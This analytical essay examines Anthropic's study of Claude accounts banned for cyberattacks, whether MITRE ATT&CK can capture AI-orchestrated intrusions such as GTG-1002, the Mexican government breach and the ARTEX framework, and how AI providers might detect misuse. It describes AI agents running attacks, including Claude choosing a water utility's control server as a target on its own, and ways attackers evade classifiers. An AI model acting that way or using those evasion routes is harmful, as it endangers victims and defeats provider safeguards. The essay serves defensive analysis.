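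Some of these figures are based on very few accounts. For example, fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services. If "highest-risk" meant the top tenth of the sample, a ratio of three to five would mean that only about three to five of those accounts were highest-risk.

"High-risk" is also relative here. Verizon reports that Anthropic put less than 1% of the 793 accounts it shared, or seven at most, in its high and critical tiers. Lateral movement raised the average score by about ten points, but if the tiers were the same in both publications, most of the 54 accounts with that technique must have been in the medium tier or below.

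Three other factors that analysts often use to judge attackers predicted the score poorly. One was the number of techniques, which had a correlation of 0.27 with the score (1 would be a perfect correlation) and so accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

Technical skill did little better. The researchers had Claude grade it from each user's prompts and use of tools. Because skill is part of the Threat component, they removed it from the score before comparing the two, and found a correlation of 0.28. They also ranked all the accounts with and without skill in the score and got almost the same order. This isn't surprising, since skill is one of several parts of a component worth at most 35 points.

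The first result is more interesting, but skill is difficult to grade from prompts when the model does much of the work, because an expert may type a short instruction and a novice may paste in a sophisticated one written by someone else. Such errors tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most-skilled about 20. It presents this as a small difference, though 20 is a quarter more than 16.

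The way accounts entered the sample could also have hidden a link between skill and risk. Suppose Anthropic investigates accounts when the user seems skilled or the apparent harm is serious. The sample would then leave out unskilled users who do no harm, and most of the unskilled users in it would be there because of the harm they did. Low skill would therefore go with serious harm more often among banned accounts than among users in general. Anthropic may not select accounts in exactly this way, but a weak correlation among banned users doesn't show that skill matters little among all attackers.

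The third weak predictor was the interface. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in risk among those who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools. This is odd because ARiES gives more points for the API and Claude Code than for chat. The interface may add very little to the total score, or the chat users may have scored more points on other factors. The comparison may also have been too small to detect a difference, since at most about 170 accounts had not used Claude Code.

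The 80% figure could partly result from how the accounts were selected. A session with a coding agent leaves a record of commands, files and results, so it is easier to map than a few questions in a chat window. The share of attackers who prefer Claude Code may therefore be lower than in the sample.

### How much of the finding is built in

The link between lateral movement and risk is the study's most useful finding for deciding which accounts to examine, but it is also the finding most likely to result from how the researchers built the risk score.

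They describe lateral movement, copying stored passwords and installing web shells as activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". This may mean that ARiES awards extra points for these techniques, in which case accounts that use them will score higher whatever else they do. If the rules gave an account six points for lateral movement, for example, more than half of the gap of about ten points would come from the rules. The phrase could also mean only that accounts using these techniques had high scores, which would restate the finding.

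Even on the second reading, the score and the technique aren't independent. Investigators assess actual or potential consequences under Impact. Someone moving through a company's network has usually already broken into it, so that user will tend to get more points than someone whose malware has no known victim. Anthropic's classifiers, which also contribute to the Impact score, may well react more strongly to movement through a network too.

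The researchers dealt with this problem for technical skill by removing skill from the score before testing the correlation. They report no similar test for lateral movement. That test would be harder because they would have to remove any direct weight lateral movement has in the score and also ask investigators to judge the consequences without knowing the user's techniques. A better test would compare techniques with an outcome that ARiES doesn't use, such as whether a victim later confirmed a break-in.

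The score is still reasonable, since most security professionals would agree that a user moving through a live network deserves attention before one who is disguising a script. But that judgement was already sensible before the study, and because it is built into the score, the score can't provide much new evidence for it. This objection applies less to the findings on technique counts and interface. The interface result even goes against what the scoring rules alone would produce.

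### The rise in medium-risk accounts

About 33.5% of the accounts scored medium or higher in the first six months of the study, rising to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. In its more careful summary, Anthropic calls the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

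Few accounts reached the higher tiers, so nearly all of the rise must have been from low to medium. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, about 45% of the whole sample scored above the line between those two tiers, so many accounts were probably close to it. A modest change in scores could then move a large share of them across. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about six points would produce the whole change.

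What the users asked for changed less than the risk tiers did. The median was 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. The researchers describe "a subtle directional shift" towards work inside a victim's network:

| Technique | Change from first half to second |
|---|---|
| Account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system) | +8.9% |
| Automated exfiltration (sending out stolen data automatically) | +6.2% |
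| Phishing | −8.6% |
| Developing capabilities, including malware | −12% |

These changes are all in the same direction, but they are small. If account discovery appeared 200 times in the first half, an 8.9% increase would mean 18 more cases. Lateral movement can't explain much of the rise in risk either. Even if all 54 accounts that used it were in the second half, they would make up only about 13% of that half, while the share of accounts at medium risk or above grew by 22.6 percentage points.

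Something else must have raised many of the scores, and there are several possible causes. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic's classifiers help to find the accounts and also supply part of the Impact score, so a better classifier might find more serious cases. It might also assign more points to the same conduct, if the researchers used the scores it gave at the time.

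Improvements in Claude could have had a similar effect. The Vulnerability component measures how far the model can enable the requested harm, and Anthropic released more capable models during the year. A user who made the same request in April 2025 and January 2026 might have scored higher the second time because Claude had become better at fulfilling it. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would come from a change in the model rather than in the attackers.

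Beyond the scores, the researchers also report seeing more users of low and moderate skill turn to Claude for live operations, which they had previously seen in a much smaller group. This observation deserves some weight because they read the accounts, though they don't give a number for it. They could distinguish between the explanations by rescoring both halves with the same classifiers and the same rating of the model's abilities.

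Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. This may be true, but their sample can't show it. The accounts were chosen for their detail, so the sample's size depends on how many accounts Anthropic investigated thoroughly.

### Users outside the sample

The study includes only attackers whom Anthropic had already caught, so it omits those who avoided the company's safeguards. It also omits those whom the company banned without learning much about them. If the most careful attackers split their work between accounts or providers, the study will under-represent them, and they may be the ones a provider most needs to understand.

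The study also includes no legitimate users. It shows that 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement, but a provider watching live traffic needs to know what share of the accounts that ask about lateral movement are malicious. Professional penetration testers ask about it too. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether any of the 482 techniques distinguishes attackers from security staff, students or researchers.

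Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high scores, which complicates any repeat of the study. Anthropic would find more accounts using those techniques partly because it was now looking for them, so the figures could suggest that attackers had changed their behavior even if they hadn't.

The data also leaves out attackers' use of open models that they run themselves. Cardiet and colleagues expect some attackers to move to these models as companies like Anthropic improve their safeguards. If those doing the most serious work moved first, Anthropic's data could show AI-assisted lateral movement falling while it was growing elsewhere. Cardiet and colleagues work for Vectra AI, which sells software that detects intruders inside networks. That gives them a commercial reason to stress what AI providers can't see, but their point is sound.

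The study's claim that attackers mostly use AI to get into networks "and it is working" goes further than its data. The study counts the help that users sought from Claude, but doesn't report how many of them broke into anything or whether they would have failed without that help.

The accounts also date from before Anthropic released its most capable models for general use. That may matter less than expected, because attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in all but one of the misuse cases through August that Anthropic described in September 2026. The exception was a case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities), which involved one of the newer Fable or Mythos-class models.

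### What Verizon made of the data

Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the data before completing its own study. The median among these 793 accounts was 15 techniques, and a few users had sought help with 40 or 50. Some summaries then presented the median as the total number of techniques. Verizon writes on its web page for the report that 15 "different attack techniques are now being bolstered by generative AI", and TechTarget likewise reports that attackers used AI across 15 techniques. The fuller dataset covers 482 techniques.

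Verizon's report also analyses more than 22,000 data breaches, so Verizon could compare what attackers asked Claude for with what happened to victims. Among 837 observations of techniques for gaining initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software vulnerabilities. Phishing was the way in for only 16% of the breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. It may help less experienced groups write better English without getting more people to fall for the message.

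This comparison is a useful but rough check on the assumption that more AI assistance means more successful attacks. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so the two datasets overlap by only eight months. Phishing could also have become more successful without increasing its share, if other kinds of attack grew at the same rate. Verizon acknowledges that it studies breaches of organisations, so it would miss an increase in fraud against individuals.

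Exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, rising from 20% of breaches to 31%. Verizon finds it concerning that so many of the AI-assisted techniques also exploited vulnerabilities. The two shares are close, but this doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Verizon also found that organisations had almost 50% more critical vulnerabilities to patch than a year earlier and fully fixed a smaller share of them, which could also explain the rise.

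Verizon also asked whether AI lets attackers do things that few could do before. MITRE lists the techniques used by known malware and hacking tools, so Verizon counted how many of these programs already used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median observation involved a technique that 55 of them used. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique used by only one program or none. One of these rare techniques was tampering with the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

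Verizon concludes that the main effect of AI so far is "operational", meaning that it helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Companies therefore need to keep up with faster attacks, but don't need to reinvent their defences. Verizon adds that AI is developing so fast that this assessment might be obsolete before its report appears.

The count supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows that most users wanted familiar kinds of help, but a familiar technique can still be hard to detect in a new form, and almost two-thirds of the users in Anthropic's full sample asked for help disguising files or code. ATT&CK's entries are also broad. It lists disguising code as a single technique with many known examples, so even an original method would count as common.

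Verizon notes that "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK, and that the data can't reveal entirely new techniques. The count left out any conduct without an ATT&CK entry. According to Guru and colleagues, that includes the orchestration that earned one espionage group the maximum score of 100, although the group used only 30 techniques.

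## Whether catalogues of techniques can describe autonomous attacks

Guru and colleagues argue that the espionage group with the maximum risk score was so dangerous because it had a model run most of its campaign, and that ATT&CK doesn't capture this. ATT&CK has entries for the model's individual actions, such as logging in to a server or packaging stolen files, but not for a model choosing them.

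### What orchestration means

In orchestration, a model chooses, orders and carries out the stages of an attack. This is easy to confuse with the use of many techniques, because an attack that runs from the first scan to the theft of files will involve many of them.

The number of techniques in a case doesn't show how many of the decisions the AI made. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for pieces of malware over several months. An analyst could match his requests to 40 techniques, but he made every decision himself and may never have attacked anyone. Now suppose a woman gives an AI agent the address of a hotel chain and tells it to find scans of guests' passports. The agent scans the chain's servers, breaks into one that runs old software, finds a stored password, uses it to log in to the booking system and copies the passport scans. An analyst would find about five techniques, although the agent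 made every choice after the first instruction.

An agent needs scaffolding, the code and tools that let a model carry out many steps on its own. Scaffolding passes the model's commands to other programs and returns the results, so that the model can choose the next step. Orchestration differs from older kinds of automation because the model can try something else when a step fails. Computer worms have spread without human help since the 1980s, but they repeat the steps they were programmed with.

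### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is state-sponsored. MITRE's entry on the campaign, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, dates it to September 2025 and describes the group as probably linked to China. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Guru and colleagues write that it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

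The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source penetration testing tools so that Claude could run them, read the results and choose a next step. It looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected credentials, moved through networks and sorted what it found. Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code* reports that people had to step in at only four to six critical decision points, and that the operator returned at the end to extract the data.

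According to VentureBeat, the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. That share is a weak measure of autonomy because it presumably counts a routine scan the same as a decision to break into a ministry. It could have been 90% even if people had approved every important choice. The number of human decision points, four to six, is more informative, but it is unclear whether it covers the whole campaign or each intrusion. The first would mean one decision for every five to seven targets, while the second would mean fairly close supervision.

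GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, which covered 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

### Anthropic's argument for new categories

Guru and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. ATT&CK records techniques one at a time.
2. The most dangerous actors differ from others in how they chain techniques together and how much they let a model decide.
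3. A mapping to ATT&CK can therefore make a very dangerous actor look ordinary.
4. ATT&CK therefore needs "cross-cutting categories" for autonomous behaviour and decision-making.

They name three kinds of conduct that have no entry: running a whole attack autonomously, changing course in real time, and executing an attack under AI direction without human intervention. The third would exclude the case that inspired the proposal, because Anthropic says GTG-1002's agent needed human input at a few key moments.

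The description of ATT&CK is broadly right, since an entry for remote logins has no field for who decided to log in. The claim about dangerous actors is weaker, because it relies heavily on one group and the group's score doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration. Up to 65 of the 100 points come from Threat and Impact, which mainly cover the attacker's intent and skill and the consequences of the attack. A state-backed group that had broken into government networks might have earned nearly all of those points even if its members had typed every command themselves. Autonomy would mostly affect the remaining 35 points.

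GTG-1002's techniques were also more unusual than their number suggests. The group exploited remote services, logged in remotely and packaged the data it collected. The last two techniques were much more common among the highest-risk accounts. An analyst who looked at which techniques the group used, not just how many, would have had good reason to investigate.

Guru and colleagues partly accept this, since they found that choice of technique currently distinguishes the riskiest users. Their case for new categories therefore rests partly on a forecast that ordinary attackers will also start using models inside victims' networks. Those techniques would then no longer distinguish the riskiest users, and the scaffolding would be the main remaining difference.

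### The argument for recording only behaviour

According to Positive Technologies, MITRE records behaviour regardless of which tool performs it. This is useful to defenders because a company that can detect an intruder copying passwords from memory can detect it whether a person, a script or a model issued the command. If MITRE gave the autonomous version its own entry, defenders would have two names for one event and might need the same detection for both.

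A good deal of evidence suggests that the actions are familiar. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing known methods. The programme for MITRE's conference, *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, includes a talk by Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, who argues that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years and that new technologies help create an "illusion of change".

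A victim's logs may also not show whether a person or a model made the decisions. They can record which account ran a command, on which machine and when, but an analyst would have to infer autonomy from something else. Speed, the most obvious sign, is unreliable because an ordinary script can also be fast and an autonomous attack can be slow. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) describes Chinese hackers who use AI in slow, quiet attacks to avoid detection. Adding a technique called "autonomous orchestration" would encourage analysts to guess, and their guesses would enter a catalogue that is valuable because it records what people have observed.

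But ATT&CK has never followed this approach strictly. It defines Automated Exfiltration partly by the absence of a person sending the files, and Query Public AI Services by the attacker's tool. MITRE says victims can't see much of this querying, so a technique doesn't have to be visible to the victim to be included. These precedents weaken the objection to recording autonomy in any form, but they don't show that autonomy is a technique.

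### The breach of Mexican government systems

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government networks and steal a huge number of records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* counts nine agencies and attributes the attack to a small group. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* also counts nine but describes a single operator. Dragos, an industrial security company, counts 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility. Whoever was responsible is still unidentified.

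Gambit Security, the company that discovered the breach, found that Claude had generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity, according to Live Science. The attackers also built a program of more than 17,000 lines that passed stolen data through OpenAI's models. They fed the resulting 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers back to Claude.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines the attack on the water utility, which serves the Monterrey area. Much of what Dragos found supports MITRE's approach. Public sources already documented many of the techniques, and Dragos saw no new capability against industrial equipment. The difference was how fast Claude worked. It wrote tools, tested them and fixed them when they failed, and within two days it turned a basic program for controlling infected machines into a professional-grade one. Dragos estimates that this kind of work would traditionally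 take days or weeks.

But a list of techniques would miss how Claude picked one of its targets. The attacker had asked it to gather intelligence across the utility's office network. Claude found a server there connected to the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment, recognised its importance and began looking for a way in. It then tried many likely passwords on the server's login page, without success. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had previously been interested in such equipment or knew much about it.

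ATT&CK has entries for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but not for a model picking the target. If a model can propose a target by itself, a water company can no longer safely assume that a thief looking for personal records will ignore its pumps, and an investigator can no longer safely treat an attack on the pumps as evidence of planned sabotage.

The breach was much less autonomous than GTG-1002's campaign appears to have been. Live Science reports more than 1,000 prompts and more than 5,000 executed commands, or roughly five commands per prompt. VentureBeat quotes a Gambit executive who said the model's reports listed which internal systems the human operator should attack next. For at least part of the operation, then, Claude proposed the next step and the operator, who could have ignored the advice, accepted it.

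Commentators describe this mixture differently. Check Point calls AI "the operational core of the attack". WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing security information, says in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous". Both can be right, because a model can do most of the work in an operation that a person still directs. A catalogue that only let analysts mark an attack as autonomous or not would miss this distinction.

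The victims probably couldn't have made that judgement anyway. According to Check Point, researchers discovered what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled.

### ARTEX and similar frameworks

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffolding, but attackers can now download scaffolding that someone else has built. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026, and criminals and state-linked groups were using it within weeks. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains its design. An operator supplies a target and an objective, and has relatively little to do after that. A planning agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out with security tools and record what they find in a shared graph.

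Google's 30 October report on ARTEX and similar frameworks describes recent intrusions as "highly-automated" and advises organisations on how to respond. Only the month before, Google had described the more advanced attackers as just beginning to move from basic prompts to workflows run by agents.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) comes close to a direct test of the two views, because it maps ARTEX's observed activity to ATT&CK. It lists familiar techniques, including scanning, exploiting public websites, installing web shells and stealing credentials. When ARTEX's agents tried to reach the machines that control logins on one network, their methods included pass-the-hash, Bianco's 2013 example for the top of his pyramid. Endpoint protection, software that watches individual computers for malicious activity, blocked these attempts. Defences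 against a known technique worked even though an agent was carrying it out, as MITRE's approach would predict.

The FBI's most urgent warnings, however, are in the text around the table. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Small groups could attack many organisations at once, and people with little expertise could run complex operations. These facts are not ATT&CK techniques, but they change what a defender should do. An alert that an analyst reads the next morning may be useless if a framework finishes the attack overnight, even if it would be adequate against a person working slowly. Cisco Talos warns that people may be unable to assess and react to such an attack in time, and recommends that organisations prepare to contain intrusions quickly.

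Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 2,557 systems that had hosted the framework, 1,608 of them live and publicly accessible. Not all were run by attackers, since security testers use ARTEX too. Check Point also obtained information from attackers' control consoles, which showed agents pursuing an objective with very little human involvement. As in the Mexico case, the best evidence about who was making the decisions came from the attackers' side.

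The term "full automation" would also benefit from a definition. Cisco Talos writes that it has seen these frameworks automate the full attack chain, but then lists autonomous lateral movement and data theft among the developments it expects. An earlier campaign in Google's September report is ambiguous in another way. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a system of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The system solved technical problems and changed IP addresses without an operator, but followed playbooks prepared in advance. The agents could choose how to overcome obstacles but probably had much less choice about what to do.

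### What versions 19 and 20 changed

Guru and colleagues used version 18 of ATT&CK, which MITRE replaced five weeks before their study came out. Their criticism therefore applied to an edition that was already out of date.

Using version 19 would not have changed their conclusion much, since its two main additions on AI don't describe an agent that runs an intrusion. But version 19 also added a campaign entry on GTG-1002, which says that agents executed the operations "with minimal human involvement". Anthropic's short summary says that ATT&CK has no ID for agentic orchestration. Version 19 still had no technique for it, but it would have been fairer to add that MITRE had already described the group's orchestration elsewhere in the catalogue.

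Version 20 also lists the Mexican breach as a campaign. MITRE describes it as "AI-assisted" in the release notes, and describes the GTG-1002 operation as "AI-orchestrated" in its entry. These two adjectives are the closest ATT&CK comes to a scale of autonomy, though MITRE doesn't define them in either text.

Readers can now find an autonomous attack described in ATT&CK, but an analyst who wants to count such attacks, or compare the techniques that people and agents use, still has to read every campaign description and interpret its wording. MITRE's entry on GTG-1002 also cites only Anthropic's publications, so its account of the human role depends on one company's evidence.

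### Where to record sequence, speed and autonomy

Anthropic groups several properties under orchestration, but they don't all belong together. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Attack Flow format can already represent one of them. It shows an intrusion as a diagram in which arrows connect the attacker's actions. Each action can refer to an ATT&CK technique and have a start and end time.

| Property | In the list of techniques | As a separate attribute | In a format such as Attack Flow |
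|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Poor: an entry describes one kind of action | Poor: one field can't hold a branching order | Good |
| Speed | Poor: the same technique can take a second or a week | Fair: can give the total time for an intrusion | Good: can give a time for each action |
| Degree of autonomy | Poor: almost any technique could have an autonomous version | Good | Fair: needs an extra label on each action |

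ATT&CK has moved a little towards recording the sequence of an attacker's actions. Beard (2025), in *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update*, reports that the detection strategies introduced in version 18 were meant to help users connect a possible chain of behaviour. But a record of the steps doesn't show who chose them. The diagram of the intrusion at the Portuguese hotel chain would be the same if the woman had chosen each step herself.

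Autonomy therefore fits best as a separate attribute, which an analyst could attach to a campaign or, preferably, to each action within it. This would satisfy much of Anthropic's request, because an attribute can apply to any technique, and it would not change MITRE's definitions of behaviour. MITRE already does something similar in ATLAS, where it grades techniques by the strength of the evidence that anyone has used them. The values for autonomy might be that a person chose the action, that a person approved a model's proposal, that a model chose the action, or that nobody knows.

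A record of the attack on the Monterrey water utility could then look like this, with the ATT&CK entries chosen for illustration:

| Action | Nearest ATT&CK entry | Who chose it | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the office network | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exploring that network | Remote System Discovery | The attacker | Claude |
| Picking out the industrial server as a target | None | Claude | Claude |
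| Trying likely passwords on its login page | Password Spraying | Claude, perhaps with the attacker's approval | Claude |

The third row has no technique because picking a target is a decision, and its effect appears only in the action that follows. An analyst could leave that row out and keep most of the information by recording that Claude chose to attack the login page.

Each value would also need a note of its source. The source would be Anthropic's account records for GTG-1002, the files on the attacker's servers for Monterrey, and the operators' consoles for ARTEX. A victim working only from its own logs would usually have to enter "unknown" for who chose each action. AI providers could often fill in more, but only for attacks that use their models. The FBI reports that attackers using ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, so Anthropic and OpenAI would not see many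 of these operations.

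## Turning a catalogue entry into a detector

An AI provider can miss an attack that uses its own model. ATT&CK has an entry for web shells, which are programs that let an intruder send commands to a web server, but Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't use that entry alone to identify which of a day's requests for server code came from intruders. To turn the entry into a detector, a provider needs a signal that a machine can observe, a threshold, a measured error rate and a decision about what to do with flagged accounts.

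For web shells, the signal might be code in the model's answer that takes text from a web request and runs it as a system command. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, could score each answer from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches this pattern. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would catch most web shells but also flag many hosting control panels, which run commands on servers for ordinary reasons. With a threshold of 0.95, it would flag fewer of both.

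To choose well between those thresholds, the provider needs to know how many malicious accounts each one misses and how many legitimate accounts it flags. The choice also depends on what the provider does with a match. Quietly recording it does little harm to an innocent user, but closing the account might stop a company's work for days, so closure needs much stronger evidence.

### What the provider can observe

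A provider can see prompts, the model's answers and any files the user uploads. If the model is working as an agent, the provider can also see its tool calls (the commands it sends to other programs) and their results. Tool calls and results are often more informative than a conversation. A request for a password-guessing script may never lead to anything, but a tool result can show that a guessed password has just opened an account on somebody's server.

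The checks can cover much more than what the user types. The security researcher van de Meer (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers on two recent Claude models examine everything the model reads, including its stored memory, search results and material from connected services. The provider may also have kept the account's earlier conversations.

The provider usually can't see the victim. A tool result may contain a server's address, but not whether the owner agreed to a test. The provider also can't see whether anyone used malware after copying it out of the chat, or what the same user asked another company's model. The victim often can't see the requests to the model, as MITRE concedes for T1682, so it can seldom supply the missing information.

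These gaps also make error rates hard to measure. To calculate how many attackers a detector misses, the provider has to know who the attackers are, but a ban shows only that somebody judged the account to be malicious.

### A hundred Greek names

Microsoft's March 2026 report gives examples of prompts that North Korea's fake IT workers might use. One is "Create a list of 100 Greek names." Another asks for email address formats using the name Jane Doe. Jasper Sleet uses answers like these to invent job applicants with plausible names and email addresses. But a novelist might type the first prompt, and a programmer might type both to create dummy customers for testing a database.

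If an attacker and a novelist type the same words, a classifier that reads only those words gives both the same score, so it flags both or neither, whatever the threshold.

Another of Microsoft's examples begins "I am a cybersecurity student" and asks how reverse proxies work. (A reverse proxy passes traffic to a server hidden behind it.) Microsoft lists the prompt among attempts to get around a model's safeguards by claiming a trusted role. But the claim by itself is almost no evidence either way, because real students describe themselves the same way. A provider would flag many students if it treated the claim as suspicious, and would make its safeguards easy to evade if it accepted the claim as proof of good intentions.

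MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied the same problem in company networks. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) defines an ambiguous technique as one "whose observable characteristics are insufficient to determine intent" and uses three kinds of context to resolve the ambiguity. The examples in this table are invented.

| Context | In a company network | With the Greek names |
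|---|---|---|
| Technique-level: details of the action itself | Someone runs a common command with unusual options | The user wants names to match the photograph on a particular identity card |
| Chain-level: what happens before and after | A network scan precedes the command | The same account asks for email formats, then for CVs, then for answers to interview questions |
| Peripheral: the surrounding circumstances | The person running the command doesn't work in technical support | The account writes to colleagues at four employers under four names |

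The bottom row would persuade most investigators, but the provider would need weeks of history to fill it in. Some context never reaches the provider. Microsoft shows two CVs from supposedly different applicants with slightly different versions of the same photograph. A recruiter who received both might notice, but the company whose model wrote the covering letters would probably not have seen either picture.

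### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts and 100 of them are malicious. The base rate, which is the share of accounts that are malicious, is then 0.01%.

A broad detector, which flags an account for any one suspicious behaviour, catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A linked detector, which flags an account only when several related behaviours occur together, catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

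| | Broad detector | Linked detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts caught | 90 | 60 |
| Malicious accounts missed | 10 | 40 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are malicious | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Time to review every flag, at 20 minutes each | 3,363 hours | 53 hours |

About 99 in 100 of the broad detector's flags are wrong, because 1% of a very large group is many more people than 90% of a tiny one. Someone told only that the detector was "90% accurate" might expect most of its flags to be right. Reviewing them would take two people about a year.

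The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of malicious accounts the detector catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags. When *b* is very small, the result depends heavily on the ratio of *c* to *f*, which is 90 for the broad detector and 6,000 for the linked one.

The results also depend on the base rate of malicious accounts, which the companies can only estimate and nobody outside them knows. If 1,000 of the million accounts were malicious, 8% of the broad detector's flags would be correct, compared with 86% of the linked detector's. If only ten were malicious, the figures would be 0.09% and 6%. Anthropic's 832 accounts don't establish the base rate, because they were only a selection of those it banned.

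A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit, such as requests or users. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Coding agents can send that many quickly. In practice the errors would cluster, so people who write security software would see them constantly and most users would never see one.

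### Why linked behaviours help

A linked detector can combine signals that are individually rather poor. Suppose each of three behaviours occurs in 84% of malicious accounts and 4.6% of legitimate ones. Any one of them alone would flag about 46,000 legitimate accounts in the million. If the behaviours occur independently, all three will appear in about 59% of malicious accounts (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84) but only about 0.01% of legitimate ones, which almost exactly matches the linked detector's figures.

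The order of events can provide further evidence. An account that discusses stored passwords one week and remote logins the next may belong to someone studying for an exam. But if an agent copies a password from one computer and uses it on another a minute later, the sequence is far less likely to be a coincidence, because the second action depends on the first.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the behaviours are independent of one another. A penetration tester scans networks, collects passwords and moves between machines in much the same order as an intruder, because the job is to do what an intruder does. Suppose 500 testers are among the legitimate users and the linked detector flags all of them as well as the 100 others. Only 60 of its 660 flags, or 9%, would then be correct. Adding more attack behaviours to the detector would stop it flagging novelists and students,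 but it would still flag most of the testers. To tell testers from intruders, the provider needs evidence of permission, which an attack sequence doesn't contain.

Linked detectors also miss attackers who use a model for only one step. A fraudster who has a model polish a single email and does everything else by hand will never complete the pattern. They also miss attackers who divide the work among several companies' models. If an attacker opens a new account for each request, as a Russian-speaking malware developer described by OpenAI did, the detector works only if the provider can link the accounts.

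Requiring a sequence of behaviours also delays detection. If the third behaviour is the theft of files, a detector that requires it will raise the alarm after the theft has begun. A provider might therefore block a few plainly harmful requests immediately and use linked behaviours to decide which accounts to investigate.

### What MITRE measures

Companies that defend their own networks often show their detection coverage on a chart of ATT&CK techniques, colouring a box green if they have at least one rule for that technique. Virkud, Inam and colleagues warn in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024) that customers could take 99% coverage to mean 99% security.

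MITRE's Summiting the Pyramid project has tried to replace the green box with more informative scores. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains that the original method scores each rule on two scales. The first rates what the rule looks for, from values that attackers can easily change, such as a file hash, at level 1 to traces that are core to the technique at level 5. The second rates how hard it is for an attacker to tamper with the data source. Unlike Bianco's pyramid, which ranked kinds of evidence, this method can compare two rules for the same technique.

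An AI provider could use similar scales. A rule that looks for code that takes commands from a web request and runs them is much harder to evade than an exact match on a prompt, because every web shell has to do this. An attacker could still evade the rule by asking for the two halves of the program in separate conversations. On the other scale, the provider has an advantage over a company whose network has been invaded, because the intruder can't normally delete the provider's logs. But the user writes much of their content, including any claim to be a student.

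*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, September 2026) added a measure called implementation coverage. An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task in Windows by using PowerShell, changing the Registry directly or running schtasks.exe. If MITRE has identified eight implementations of a technique and a company's rules can detect two, its coverage is 2/8. An ordinary chart would show the same green box for 2/8 and 8/8.

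Feffer combines this with two measures of a signal's quality, robustness (how hard it is to evade) and precision (how well it separates malicious from harmless activity). Signals that do better on one measure often do worse on the other, as Paine and colleagues pointed out about durability and precision.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense then applied these ideas to 144 detection rules for Windows security logs, written in Sigma, a common format for sharing such rules. It found that you can't tell from an ATT&CK mapping alone how deep or how good the detection is. In a second case study, based on the behaviour of the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon, it found that high coverage of techniques can hide weak rules and missed ways of performing those techniques.

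The same could easily happen to a provider that described its classifiers by technique. A user can get a model's help with stealing passwords from a browser in at least four ways: asking for a new program, uploading a broken one for repair, asking a series of small questions about where browsers keep passwords and how they encrypt them, or telling an agent with access to the computer to fetch them. A classifier trained on requests for new programs might miss the other three, even though a chart could truthfully mark the technique as covered.

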